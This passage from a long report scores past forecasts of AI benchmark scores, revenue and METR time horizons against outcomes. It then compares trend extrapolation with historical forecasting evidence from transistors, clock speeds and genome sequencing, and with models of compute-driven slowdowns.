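Seven of the ten forecasts meet the factor-of-two standard, and the median miss is a factor of about 1.7. On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the trend-line and crowd forecasts were nearly the same and missed in the same direction, so the error seems to have depended more on the benchmark than on the method.

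On RE-Bench, the survey's respondents did much better than Pimpale and colleagues, who had fitted their curves mostly to models that predate training in step-by-step reasoning and warned that this might make their forecasts too cautious. METR had also made little effort to get good scores from the models in the RE-Bench data they used. The respondents could roughly allow for both problems, and many had already seen the first results of o3, a reasoning model. The score of 1.13 is uncertain because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher.

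The trend projection was more accurate than a forecast of no change on all three benchmarks. A no-change forecast would have been too low by a factor of 2.6 on SWE-bench Verified (starting from 62.2%, a leading public result at the time), 8.5 on Cybench and 1.9 on RE-Bench. If it had started instead from the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, it would have missed by a factor of 1.7, about as much as the crowd's forecast of 88% did.

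Many of those respondents had argued that benchmark scores quickly approach the maximum once they start climbing the steep part of an S-curve. This is often true, but progress near the top is hard to forecast because it depends on how many of the remaining problems are unusually difficult or faulty. Together, all the models that Epoch AI had run on SWE-bench Verified solved only 87% of the problems.

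The Cybench error had other causes. Some respondents ignored the existing trend and reasoned from how hard the tasks looked. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores on a test of hacking skill.

### How good were the ranges?

Respondents to the AI Digest survey could give an 80% range for each forecast. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the result, and the average was 81%. This is close to the ideal of 80%, but only about 130 to 150 of the some 350 to 380 people who answered each question gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones. Everyone was also forecasting the same five results, so the ranges are not independent tests.

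Pimpale and colleagues forecast ranges for dates instead of scores. They expected a model to match the human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model did so by the end of 2025, a year ahead of the central forecast but inside the interval. The interval was almost eight years long, which made it likely to contain the right date but of little use for planning.

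The survey's respondents were worst calibrated on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the result was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of the 80% ranges contained it. The forecast shows how errors in the starting value and the growth rate multiply, although revenue is not a measure of capability. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, a figure several months out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, or 1.4 times as much. Revenue then grew 4.8-fold, also 1.4 times the 3.4-fold growth that the forecast implied from the outdated figure. Together, these two roughly equal errors made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.9.

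### Forecasts of the time horizon

Forecasters who worked directly with METR's horizon have a more erratic record. At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought very fast progress was plausible that year. By his later account, this might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 138 minutes on TH1, so the fast scenario was too high by a factor of 3.5. It was never his central forecast, but its failure led him to roughly halve the probability he gave to AI fully automating AI research within three years (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025).

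He then forecast a doubling about every 170 days for the next two years, slightly faster than the long-run trend. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on TH1.1, that rate gives 7.5 hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours that month, so the new forecast was too low by a factor of 1.6 after only six months.

Other people who extended the trend in 2025 also missed in both directions:

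- Around the middle of the year, one analyst used a doubling time of 3.45 months to project an 80% horizon of 98 minutes by December. Even Claude Opus 4.6, two months after that date, had an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour.
- Late in the year, another analyst looked at the slower stretch from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and calculated that, if it continued, the 50% horizon would reach eight hours in September 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February.

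In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had come third among the 421 respondents to the AI Digest survey, forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she explains that Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours and that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Continuing that trend would give somewhat under 20 hours, which she raised to 24 because growth might recently have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

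A few weeks later she withdrew the forecast as much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had arrived only two and a half months after its predecessor. She did not take its 12-hour estimate literally, because the interval around it was so wide, and gave more weight to its results on the long tasks. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that would take a person more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

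So far the withdrawn forecast looks better than its replacement. Faisal relays press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models had reached about one working week on METR's new TH2 suite by November 2026. If a working week is 40 hours, the withdrawn forecast of 24 hours was too low by a factor of 1.7, and the replacement forecast of 100 hours was too high by a factor of 2.5. Forty hours is at the upper edge of her original range.

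That comparison rests on a rounded, second-hand figure from a suite that did not exist when she made either forecast, and one more release before the end of December could reverse it. If the figure rose to 80 hours, the original forecast would be too low by a factor of 3.3 and the revised one would be almost right.

Another analyst argued early in 2026 that the fast growth of the previous two years would not last. The analyst attributed it to companies rapidly expanding a kind of training that had started as a very small share of their computing budgets, and expected growth to return to the trend of doubling every seven months during 2026 or 2027. TH2's reported doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet, although much of the forecast period lies ahead.

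| Forecast | Made | Method | Result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt: 8 hours plausible by August 2025 | early 2025 | judgement | 2.3 hours (TH1) | 3.5× too high |
| 98 minutes at 80% success by December 2025 | mid-2025 | trend | a little over an hour in February 2026 | too high |
| Greenblatt: a doubling every 170 days, or 7.5 hours by February 2026 | August 2025 | judgement | 12 hours (TH1.1) | 1.6× too low |
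| 8 hours in September 2026 | late 2025 | trend | reached in February 2026 | seven months late |
| Cotra: 24 hours (15 to 40) by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | trend, adjusted | about 40 hours (TH2) by November | 1.7× too low so far |
| Cotra: over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | February 2026 | judgement | about 40 hours (TH2) by November | 2.5× too high so far |
| Growth slows to a seven-month doubling in 2026 or 2027 | early 2026 | judgement | 3.6 months reported for TH2 | too slow so far |

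### Replaying the projection from earlier dates

Published forecasts depend on who chose to publish and when. A rolling-origin test avoids this problem. The forecaster picks a past date, projects forward using only data up to that date, and compares the projection with what followed.

The next table does this for four starting points in METR's series. Each projection starts from the record on the day a new record-setting model came out and runs for exactly one year. One column assumes that the record doubles every seven months, another that it grows by the same factor as in the year before the starting point, and the last that it doubles every four months.

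| Start | Record then | Record a year later | Seven-month rate | Last year's growth repeated | Four-month rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (TH1) | 5.4 min | 8.5 min | 18 min (2.1× too high) | – | 43 min (5.1× too high) |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 (TH1) | 9.2 min | 94 min | 30 min (3.1× too low) | 16 min (6.0× too low) | 74 min (1.3× too low) |
| o1, December 2024 (TH1) | 39 min | 4.8 hours | 2.1 hours (2.3× too low) | 3.0 hours (1.6× too low) | 5.2 hours (1.1× too high) |
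| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (TH1.1) | 60 min | 12 hours | 3.3 hours (3.7× too low) | 6.9 hours (1.7× too low) | 8.0 hours (1.5× too low) |

Forecasts that assume a seven-month doubling time fail the factor-of-two standard in all four years. That doubling time roughly matches the full record available at each starting date, since the horizon had doubled every 203 to 236 days between GPT-2 and each of those dates. Forecasts based on the full record would therefore have been too high in the first year and too low in the other three.

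The four-month rate meets the standard in three cases out of four, but this is partly hindsight, because nobody had good grounds for choosing it in March 2023 or May 2024. In the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the record rose by a factor of 1.7, a doubling time of a year and a half. A forecaster in May 2024 who relied only on recent data would have expected growth to stay slow, but the horizon grew tenfold over the next year. In the first case, a forecast of no change is more accurate than either rate, with an error of 1.6.

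METR's published growth rates don't show how much growth varied from year to year. The record grew by factors of 1.6, 10, 7 and 12 in these four years, although a straight line through the logarithms fits the whole series very well. A trend that fits six years well can still be far off in any one of them.

The last row also depends on the uncertain value for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of METR's robustness checks gave seven to eight hours. With that value, the four-month projection would have been almost exact, but the seven-month projection would still have been too low by a factor of more than two.

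Nobody could have made these forecasts in real time, because METR published its first time horizons in March 2025. The test shows how the rules would have performed on METR's later measurements of older models.

### Starting from GPT-5, across three task suites

A forecast made in August 2025 is harder to score, because METR changed its tasks twice in the following 15 months. GPT-5's time horizon was then 138 minutes on TH1. Projected six months ahead, to the release of Claude Opus 4.6, that gives 4.2 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months and 6.5 hours if it doubles every four. Opus 4.6 measured 12 hours, so these projections were too low by factors of 2.9 and 1.8.

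Much of that error comes from the change of task suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses the same tasks as the 12-hour value, gives GPT-5 a time horizon of 214 minutes. Projecting from that value gives 6.4 and 10.1 hours, which reduces the errors to factors of 1.9 and 1.2. A forecast stated in hours on TH1 would have been too low by more than half a doubling because METR changed the tasks.

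The comparison over the longer period is even rougher. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about 13 months after GPT-5. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes on TH1.1, doubling every seven months gives 13 hours for that date, and doubling every four months gives 33 hours. Astra's measured horizon on TH2 is roughly 40 hours, so the faster rate again looks close and the slower one is too low by a factor of three. But if GPT-5's horizon differs as much between TH1.1 and TH2 as it does between TH1 and TH1.1, both errors would change by a factor of 1.6. Kinniment and colleagues, who introduced TH2, warn in their paper's title that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

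The change in tasks can even reverse the direction of a forecast's error. Projecting a year ahead from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by repeating the previous year's growth gives a horizon of 6.9 hours if that growth is measured on TH1, as it would have been in early 2025. The older GPT-4 models have much shorter horizons on TH1.1, so the measured growth is faster and the same method gives almost 17 hours. The first projection is too low by a factor of 1.7 and the second is too high by a factor of 1.4, although both are based on the same models.

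### Do the errors lean one way?

Six of the ten benchmark forecasts in the table were clearly below the result, and only two were above it, both on SWE-bench Verified. Of the forecasts for the two contest questions without exact figures, one was too low and the other too high. An older review by a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy found that earlier forecasts had also underestimated progress on benchmarks, but had overestimated growth in computing power, in research output and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. The reviewer cautions that nobody else had checked the results thoroughly.

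Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research may also have been too low. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR has since estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. METR's interval is 1.3 to 3 times, so its lower end equals the top of Greenblatt's range, and the two estimates may not measure quite the same thing.

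Raising every forecast to correct for all this would have made an already bad projection for the year from March 2023 worse. It would also have made forecasts less accurate for people who already expected fast progress, such as Greenblatt in early 2025. An Epoch AI writer predicted in May 2025 that FrontierMath scores would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and considered even 75% reasonable, but the result was 40.7%.

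Many of the misses fit another pattern, in which forecasters give too much weight to the latest release. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% too low before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10% too high afterwards. o3 had raised the best score from 2% to around 25%. GPT-5 looked like a return to modest growth, and Greenblatt's next forecast was too low. The projection from the slow stretch that ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was also too low. Cotra raised her forecast from 24 hours to over 100 hours after a single model, which currently looks like an overcorrection.

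Because frontier capability advances in steps, the recent growth rate looks high after a large release and low after a few quiet months, even if the underlying rate has not changed. The pattern is only suggestive, because it is easy to find in a few cases whose results are already known. Still, a forecaster who ignored new releases throughout 2025 would have kept the seven-month rate, which was less accurate than any of Greenblatt's or Cotra's central forecasts.

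### How many cases are there really?

The tables list 17 forecasts and the replay adds about ten more, but these forecasts are far from independent. The eight benchmark forecasts for 2025 cover five tests and the same few models. Epoch AI notes that scores on these tests rise and fall together, perhaps because they reflect the same general ability. If AI had progressed slowly in 2025, nearly all eight forecasts would have been too high. The three horizon forecasts for 2026 likewise depend on a few model releases, and two of the replayed years, starting in December 2024 and February 2025, overlap by more than nine months.

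The evidence covers about five years. Progress was much faster than professionals expected in 2021–22, at least on mathematics, and close to Steinhardt's expectations in 2022–23. On METR's tasks, it was slow in 2023–24. It was fast in 2025 and has been so far in 2026. With each period counted as one observation, there are only about five, so even a strong tendency for forecasts to be too low could be chance.

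No one published forecasts of METR's time horizon during the slow year, because the measure did not yet exist. If METR had published its chart in March 2023, people would probably have projected the long-run trend and been too high by a factor of two. Public forecasts of the horizon have tended to be too low partly because they were all made during a period of fast growth.

Selection also affects which individual forecasts get discussed. Cotra revisited hers ten months early because a new model had surprised her, whereas an author has little reason to write a second post about a forecast that stays on track. Astral Codex Ten puts the sigmoid fit by Ge and colleagues first in its list of premature slowdown forecasts, but the list leaves out slowdown forecasts that proved right, so it cannot show how often such forecasts fail. In Steinhardt's contest, the MATH result makes a much better story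 than the result for adversarial CIFAR-10, where the forecasters expected more progress than occurred.

Critics and supporters of a forecast can also choose the measure after the fact. Zvi says the speed-up at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Naam argues that the same scenario is far too fast, because the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implies. Each uses a measure that supports his case, and no one had agreed on either measure as a test when the scenario was published.

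The contest and the survey suffer least from these problems, because their organisers fixed the questions, deadlines and scoring in advance and reported every result. But they still had to choose benchmarks with room for improvement, which people build around tasks that current models do badly. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was too far beyond what models could do. A score that starts near zero can surprise forecasters by rising sevenfold, but it has almost no room to fall.

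## How often exponential trends in other technologies have held

Researchers can check a forecasting method against perhaps five independent years of AI progress. For other technologies, they have decades of data on dozens of products, and they have backtested forecasts on those data in the same way.

### Replaying forecasts for 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tests six rules for how costs fall, using yearly costs and production figures for 62 products, from transistors to beer, over spans of 10 to 39 years. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, it falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A third rule predicts cost from the current year's production alone, and the remaining three add a delay or combine two of the others.

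For each product, the researchers fitted each forecasting rule to the data before a chosen year and forecast all later years, then repeated this for every possible starting year. They dropped one of the six rules, a mixture of time and production, because it fitted the past well but forecast badly. Of the remaining five, Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The typical error for all five works out to about 10% one year ahead and a factor of about 1.5 ten years ahead.

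Moore's and Wright's laws perform so similarly because production of most products also grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles at regular intervals, a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year. The two laws give different forecasts only when production growth changes. Even then, knowing future production would have prevented few large errors. The follow-up study *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar error in the same direction.

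### A technology as a random walk

A regression treats each departure from the trend line as temporary, so the next value is expected back near the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assume instead that departures are permanent. In their model, the logarithm of a product's cost follows a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock

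The forecast starts from the latest value and adds the average past change for each year ahead. That average depends only on the first and last values in the sample, because everything in between cancels. The variance of the forecast error is

K² × (τ + τ² / m)

Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The term τ comes from new shocks, which accumulate over time, and it would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, which repeats every year. With five past changes, the two terms are 1 and 0.2 for a one-year forecast, and 10 and 20 for a ten-year forecast. Most of the error a year ahead therefore comes from unforeseeable shocks. Because the forecaster must also estimate K, the ranges should use Student's t-distribution,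 which is wider than the normal distribution when data are few.

Farmer and Lafond tested exponential forecasts on 53 technologies, using only five past changes for each forecast. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as their formula for forecast error implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

They explained the excess by letting shocks carry over, so that a fraction θ of each year's shock recurs in the following year. The variance then becomes

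K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

With θ = 0, this reduces to the simple formula. A value of 0.63 matched the errors well. The correction hardly changes a forecast one step ahead, because a shock takes time to recur, but with a long record it nearly doubles the variance of forecasts far ahead. Farmer and Lafond got only about 0.25 when they estimated θ from the individual products, so the higher value may also reflect something else, such as occasional changes of trend. One and two years ahead, the actual errors were somewhat larger than even the corrected model predicts, though within its margin of error.

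The forecasts improved as the researchers used more history, up to the 16 yearly changes they could test in detail. This is a reason to fit METR's trend to the whole record since 2019. But in every replay on METR's data, forecasts using the long-run rate were off by more than a factor of two.

Farmer and Lafond's test also favors trends more than it appears to. They began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no significant improvement over the full period, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster in the middle of that period could not have known which cost declines would not last.

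### The random walk applied to METR's series

Among the horizons that METR (2026) published with TH1.1 are those of seven models that each set a new record:

| Model | Released | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 3.6 min |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min |
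| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 min |

Applying the formula requires assuming that the drift is constant, the horizons are exact and each shock is permanent. Because the gaps between releases are uneven, the calculation also assumes that a shock's variance is proportional to the time that has passed, and replaces m with the length of the record, 2.7 years.

Over that time the horizon grew 91-fold, or 2.4 doublings a year. K is 1.53 doublings, so a typical year's shock multiplies or divides the horizon by 2.9. The variance of a one-year forecast is 1.53² × (1 + 1/2.7) = 3.2, so its standard deviation is 1.8 doublings. With six steps, the 95% range extends 2.57 standard deviations either side of the forecast, or a factor of 24 each way.

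The next table compares forecasts for November 2026. A straight line through the same seven models has a doubling time of 131 days, the same as METR's own fit since 2023.

| Method | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's interval for the growth rate alone | 37 hours | 26 to 57 hours |
| Regression prediction interval | 33 hours | 3 to 350 hours |
| Random walk | 28 hours | 1.2 to 690 hours |
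| Random walk with θ = 0.63 | 28 hours | 0.6 to 1,300 hours |

The central forecasts nearly agree, but the random walk's range is more than twice as wide in each direction as the regression's. Under the random walk, a one-year forecast has only about a 40% chance of meeting the factor-of-two standard. The press reported roughly 40 hours for TH2 in November 2026, which is close to the middle of all four ranges and so doesn't help to choose between them.

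The random walk describes METR's data poorly in several ways. Farmer and Lafond used yearly costs, most of them industry-wide, whereas METR's frontier is a series of records, which cannot fall. Yet the lower end of the random walk's range is far below the 320 minutes that Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached, so a forecaster should cut the range off at 320 minutes.

Measurement error also inflates K. o3 came only 51 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its horizon was twice as long. This step accounts for more than a quarter of the estimated variance, although METR's intervals for the two models overlap. If part of the jump was noise, the forecasting model wrongly treats that noise as a permanent shock and projects more shocks like it, so the factor of 24 is probably too pessimistic about measured progress on a fixed suite.

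The random walk model also assumes a constant drift. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the TH1.1 release, argues that growth sped up in 2024. If so, the model wrongly treats part of that change as random shocks.

The estimate of K is crude, but it has some outside support. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also less predictable. Across their sample, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. METR's seven records improve at a rate of 1.67. At that rate, this relation gives a K of 1.29, and a curved version gives 0.73. The value from METR's data is 1.06, between the two. AI horizons therefore look about as erratic as one would expect of something improving so fast. However, this extrapolates the relation far beyond the sample, in which the fastest-improving technology, genome sequencing, had a rate of 0.84.

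### How often trends break

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends, measuring each jump by how many years early the new value arrived. For example, if a bridge beats a ten-year-old record span by an amount that would have taken 50 years at the previous rate of progress, the jump is 40 years.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) looked for abrupt jumps in past technological trends to help people reason about abrupt progress in AI. It found 88 jumps that each equalled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Only 14 of them were both larger than a hundred years and clear departures from a well-formed trend, and ten events caused all 14. Nuclear weapons, for example, delivered about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight.

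On average, a trend had one of these large, clear jumps per thousand years, or a 0.1% chance per year. This is a loose upper bound, because AI Impacts' researchers chose trends that they thought might contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* avoids that problem by taking 50 technologies more or less at random. Between 4 and 12 of them had a big discontinuity, and the chance for those technologies was about 1% per year. The average across all 50 was between 0.1% and 0.2% per year, which is close to AI Impacts' figure.

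These low rates are little help in judging a one-year forecast of the time horizon. AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress, which suits slow trends. But if the time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is a factor of more than 100,000, so a release that beat its forecast a thousandfold would not count even in the survey's smaller category. The survey also counts only sudden gains, so it doesn't measure how often trends stall.

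AI Impacts' evidence on changes in the rate of progress is more useful than its evidence on sudden jumps. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a discovery in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The airspeed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year until a flight in 1956, and by 129 miles per hour a year afterwards. AI Impacts did not count these changes as systematically as it counted jumps, so its data don't provide a rate for how often they happen.

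### Trends against expert judgement

Historical comparisons between trends and expert predictions are incomplete, partly because the experts were often answering a different question. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reviews the technologies that MIT Technology Review predicted would become breakthroughs, and finds the predictions poor. It suggests that watching for rapid, sustained improvement, as in electronic components, might better identify successful technologies. This supports paying attention to trends, but the study did not test whether projecting them gives accurate numbers.

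Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three. They suspect that vested interests and herding affect expert forecasts, but they recommend using such forecasts alongside trend extrapolation.

The same paper projected from the growth of solar energy that it would supply 20% of energy consumption by 2027. It contrasted this with an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels supply 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of final energy use, so the trend projection will miss by a wide margin. The agency's scenario may well turn out too cautious. However, the trend projection covered more than a decade, so a modest error in the growth rate had time to compound.

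### Transistors, clock speeds and genomes

Three well-documented cases show what a forecaster working one year at a time would have experienced.

**Transistor counts** kept growing. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion. The count doubled 25 times in just over 50 years, or once every two years, which is a factor of 1.4 a year.

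Even on a trend this regular, a year-ahead forecast could fail. Suppose someone had forecast the record transistor count among Intel's mainstream processors each year by multiplying the current record by 1.4. Between 1972 and 1993, the forecast would have missed by more than a factor of two in 3 of the 22 years. In those three years, 1978, 1982 and 1989, Intel released chips with three to five times as many transistors as the last, and each forecast would have been too low by a factor of a little over three. The underlying trend had not changed, but the record rose in steps, as METR's frontier does.

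**Clock speed**, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, stalled. Intel's fastest desktop processor went from 66 megahertz in early 1993 to 3.06 gigahertz in late 2002, growing by a factor of 1.5 a year. Then heat became unmanageable. The record reached 3.8 gigahertz in November 2004 and stayed there for years.

One-year forecasts of clock speed that extended the average growth since 1993 would have been too high by a factor of 1.4 for the end of 2003, 1.2 for 2004 and 1.4 for 2005. All three pass the factor-of-two standard, although a forecast of no change would have been closer each time. The end of the trend caused a much larger error over longer periods. A five-year forecast made in 2002 would have been about 22 gigahertz, nearly six times too high.

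By contrast, the cost of **genome sequencing** has fallen at very uneven rates. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome since 2001. By October 2007 it had fallen from $95 million to $7.1 million, or about 35% a year. Laboratories then switched to a new generation of machines, and a year later the cost was $343,000. By October 2011 it was $7,700. It barely moved for the next three years, then fell to about $1,200 in late 2015.

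A forecaster who updated the average rate of decline every year would have expected a cost of $4.6 million in October 2008, more than 13 times the actual cost. By 2012 the average included the years of fast decline, but the decline had just slowed, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.2. Of the 12 forecasts for 2004 to 2015, five missed by more than a factor of two, three of them too high and two too low.

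| Trend | Typical improvement per year | One-year misses beyond a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on Intel processors, 1972–1993 | 1.4× | 3 of 22 |
| Clock speed, 2003–2005 | 1.5× before the stall | 0 of 3 |
| Cost of sequencing a genome, 2004–2015 | 2.3× | 5 of 12 |

The faster a trend was growing before it stalled, the larger the forecast error. If growth stops completely, a one-year forecast is too high by the factor the trend was expected to grow in that year. That factor was only 1.5 for clock speed, but it would be 8 for a time horizon that doubles every four months. The long survival of Moore's law is therefore less reassuring for AI than it seems, because most technologies improve too slowly for a one-year forecast to be badly wrong. Of the 53 improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's sample, 48 became cheaper by 12% a year or less.

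Sequencing in 2008 also shows that AI Impacts' method can leave out a break that would ruin a one-year forecast. The cost of sequencing fell 21-fold that year, which would have taken seven years at the old rate. That put it six years ahead of the old trend, a jump too small to be counted in the survey.

### Is AI the same kind of thing?

Nagy and colleagues found that exponential improvement is common across technologies and that information technology differs in how fast it improves. This contradicts the Bill Gates remark that opens their paper, which says that exponential improvement is rare and that computing has given people false expectations. If the same process drives progress in products as different as those they studied, there is no obvious reason to exclude AI. The match between METR's K and the pattern in other technologies also suggests that AI belongs with them.

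Progress on older measures of AI also looks fairly ordinary. AI Impacts found that the rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate between 1984 and 2018. It also found no such jump in image recognition in 2012, when AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep-learning boom, won the main competition, though it had only two earlier years of results for comparison. People who expect smooth progress in AI often argue that jumps happen in fields where few people have been trying, because a large, well-funded effort will already have made the easy gains. By that argument, a jump is less likely in the coding skills that METR tests, since companies now work very hard on them. But hundreds of companies and laboratories were also trying to make sequencing cheaper in 2007, so heavy investment may not rule out a jump.

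The units are a more serious difference. A dollar per transistor means roughly the same thing from one year to the next. Farmer and Lafond call the search for such constant units a ubiquitous problem, and METR's unit, the time a task takes humans, is less constant than most. Nguyen and Fithian showed that doubling this time does not always make a task harder by the same amount, and METR's task suite has changed twice. Also, a technology's cost can fall only as fast as firms find savings, whereas a small gain in a model's reliability per step can let it complete much longer tasks.

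AI may also differ because it can help to build its successor. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic to AI, though with great uncertainty. METR also says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up, and that before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades without obviously accelerating the transistor trend, so this kind of help need not break an exponential trend. But Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and they consider Moore's law a reasonable approximation only over short periods.

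These differences matter less for a forecast one year ahead than for one covering a decade, because even a real change in the process has little time to accumulate. But the average record of technologies that improve by a few per cent a year is a poor guide to AI. Genome sequencing is the closest match in speed, and a simple trend forecast of its progress was off by more than a factor of two in about two years out of five. That result comes from only 12 forecasts of one technology, and METR's time horizon has been growing more than twice as fast.

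## What can change the pace within a year

The cost of sequencing a genome fell sharply in 2008 because laboratories had switched to a new kind of machine. People who followed the machines had a chance of predicting the fall, which no one could have predicted from the cost curve alone. METR's trend line also leaves out causes, because METR fits it only to release dates and horizons. Horizons grow because companies use more computing power, find better training methods and, increasingly, get help from AI in their own research, but companies can also decide to stop doing these things.

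### Computing power and money

In May 2018 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and Danny Hernandez published *AI and Compute* on OpenAI's website. They estimated that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and late 2017, doubling every 3.4 months, or increasing 11.5-fold a year. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this growth would stop soon, though they did not claim to know how long it would last.

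This trend in training computation stopped almost at once. The largest training run in the data was for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from October 2017. OpenAI's GPT-3, one of the largest training runs of its time, came 31 months later. By OpenAI's own figures, it used roughly twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, while the trend implied about 550 times as much. GPT-3 used less computation than the trend projected for even one year after AlphaGo Zero.

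The early growth came mostly from using more chips at once. Researchers could go quickly from a couple of graphics cards to hundreds of specialised processors because the runs were cheap by the standards of large companies. In 2018 the hardware for the biggest runs cost a few million dollars. If that hardware cost $5 million and chips gave 40% more computation per dollar each year, staying on the trend would have taken more than $150 billion of hardware for a single run by 2023.

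Epoch AI later estimated that the computation used to train frontier models grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, doubling every five to six months. This slower rate has been a better guide, and it's unlikely to change abruptly within a year because companies order chips and build data centres well in advance.

Revenue growth can speed up within a year. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold on an annualised basis in the first part of 2026. This could happen without either of the two main companies growing faster. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total.

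More money does not always mean more computation per model, either. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it set a new record on METR's chart. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI focused on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and used a smaller model. Post-training a larger model in the same way would have required more testing and data, and OpenAI was short of time because its competitors were catching up. The training compute for any single release therefore depends partly on what a company can finish before its rivals do.

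### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, try to convert growth in compute into growth in the time horizon. Becker works at METR. Their model has two parts:

- The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. An algorithm of quality 2 gets as much out of a given amount of computation as an algorithm of quality 1 gets out of twice as much.
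- Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. Improvements may become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

If the horizon and total research compute have both grown at constant rates, as they roughly did from 2019 to 2025, it follows that

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving the growth of compute halves the number of doublings in a year. Projected growth by a factor of 8 over the year would fall to 2.8, and the projection would miss the factor-of-two standard. A projected factor of 3.3 would fall to 1.8, which is just within the standard.

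To test the first part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same algorithms. The logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and it nearly did, with an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after correcting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The slope was about 0.45, which means that ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute. The trend levelled off somewhat at the top, and most of the horizons were estimates from other benchmarks.

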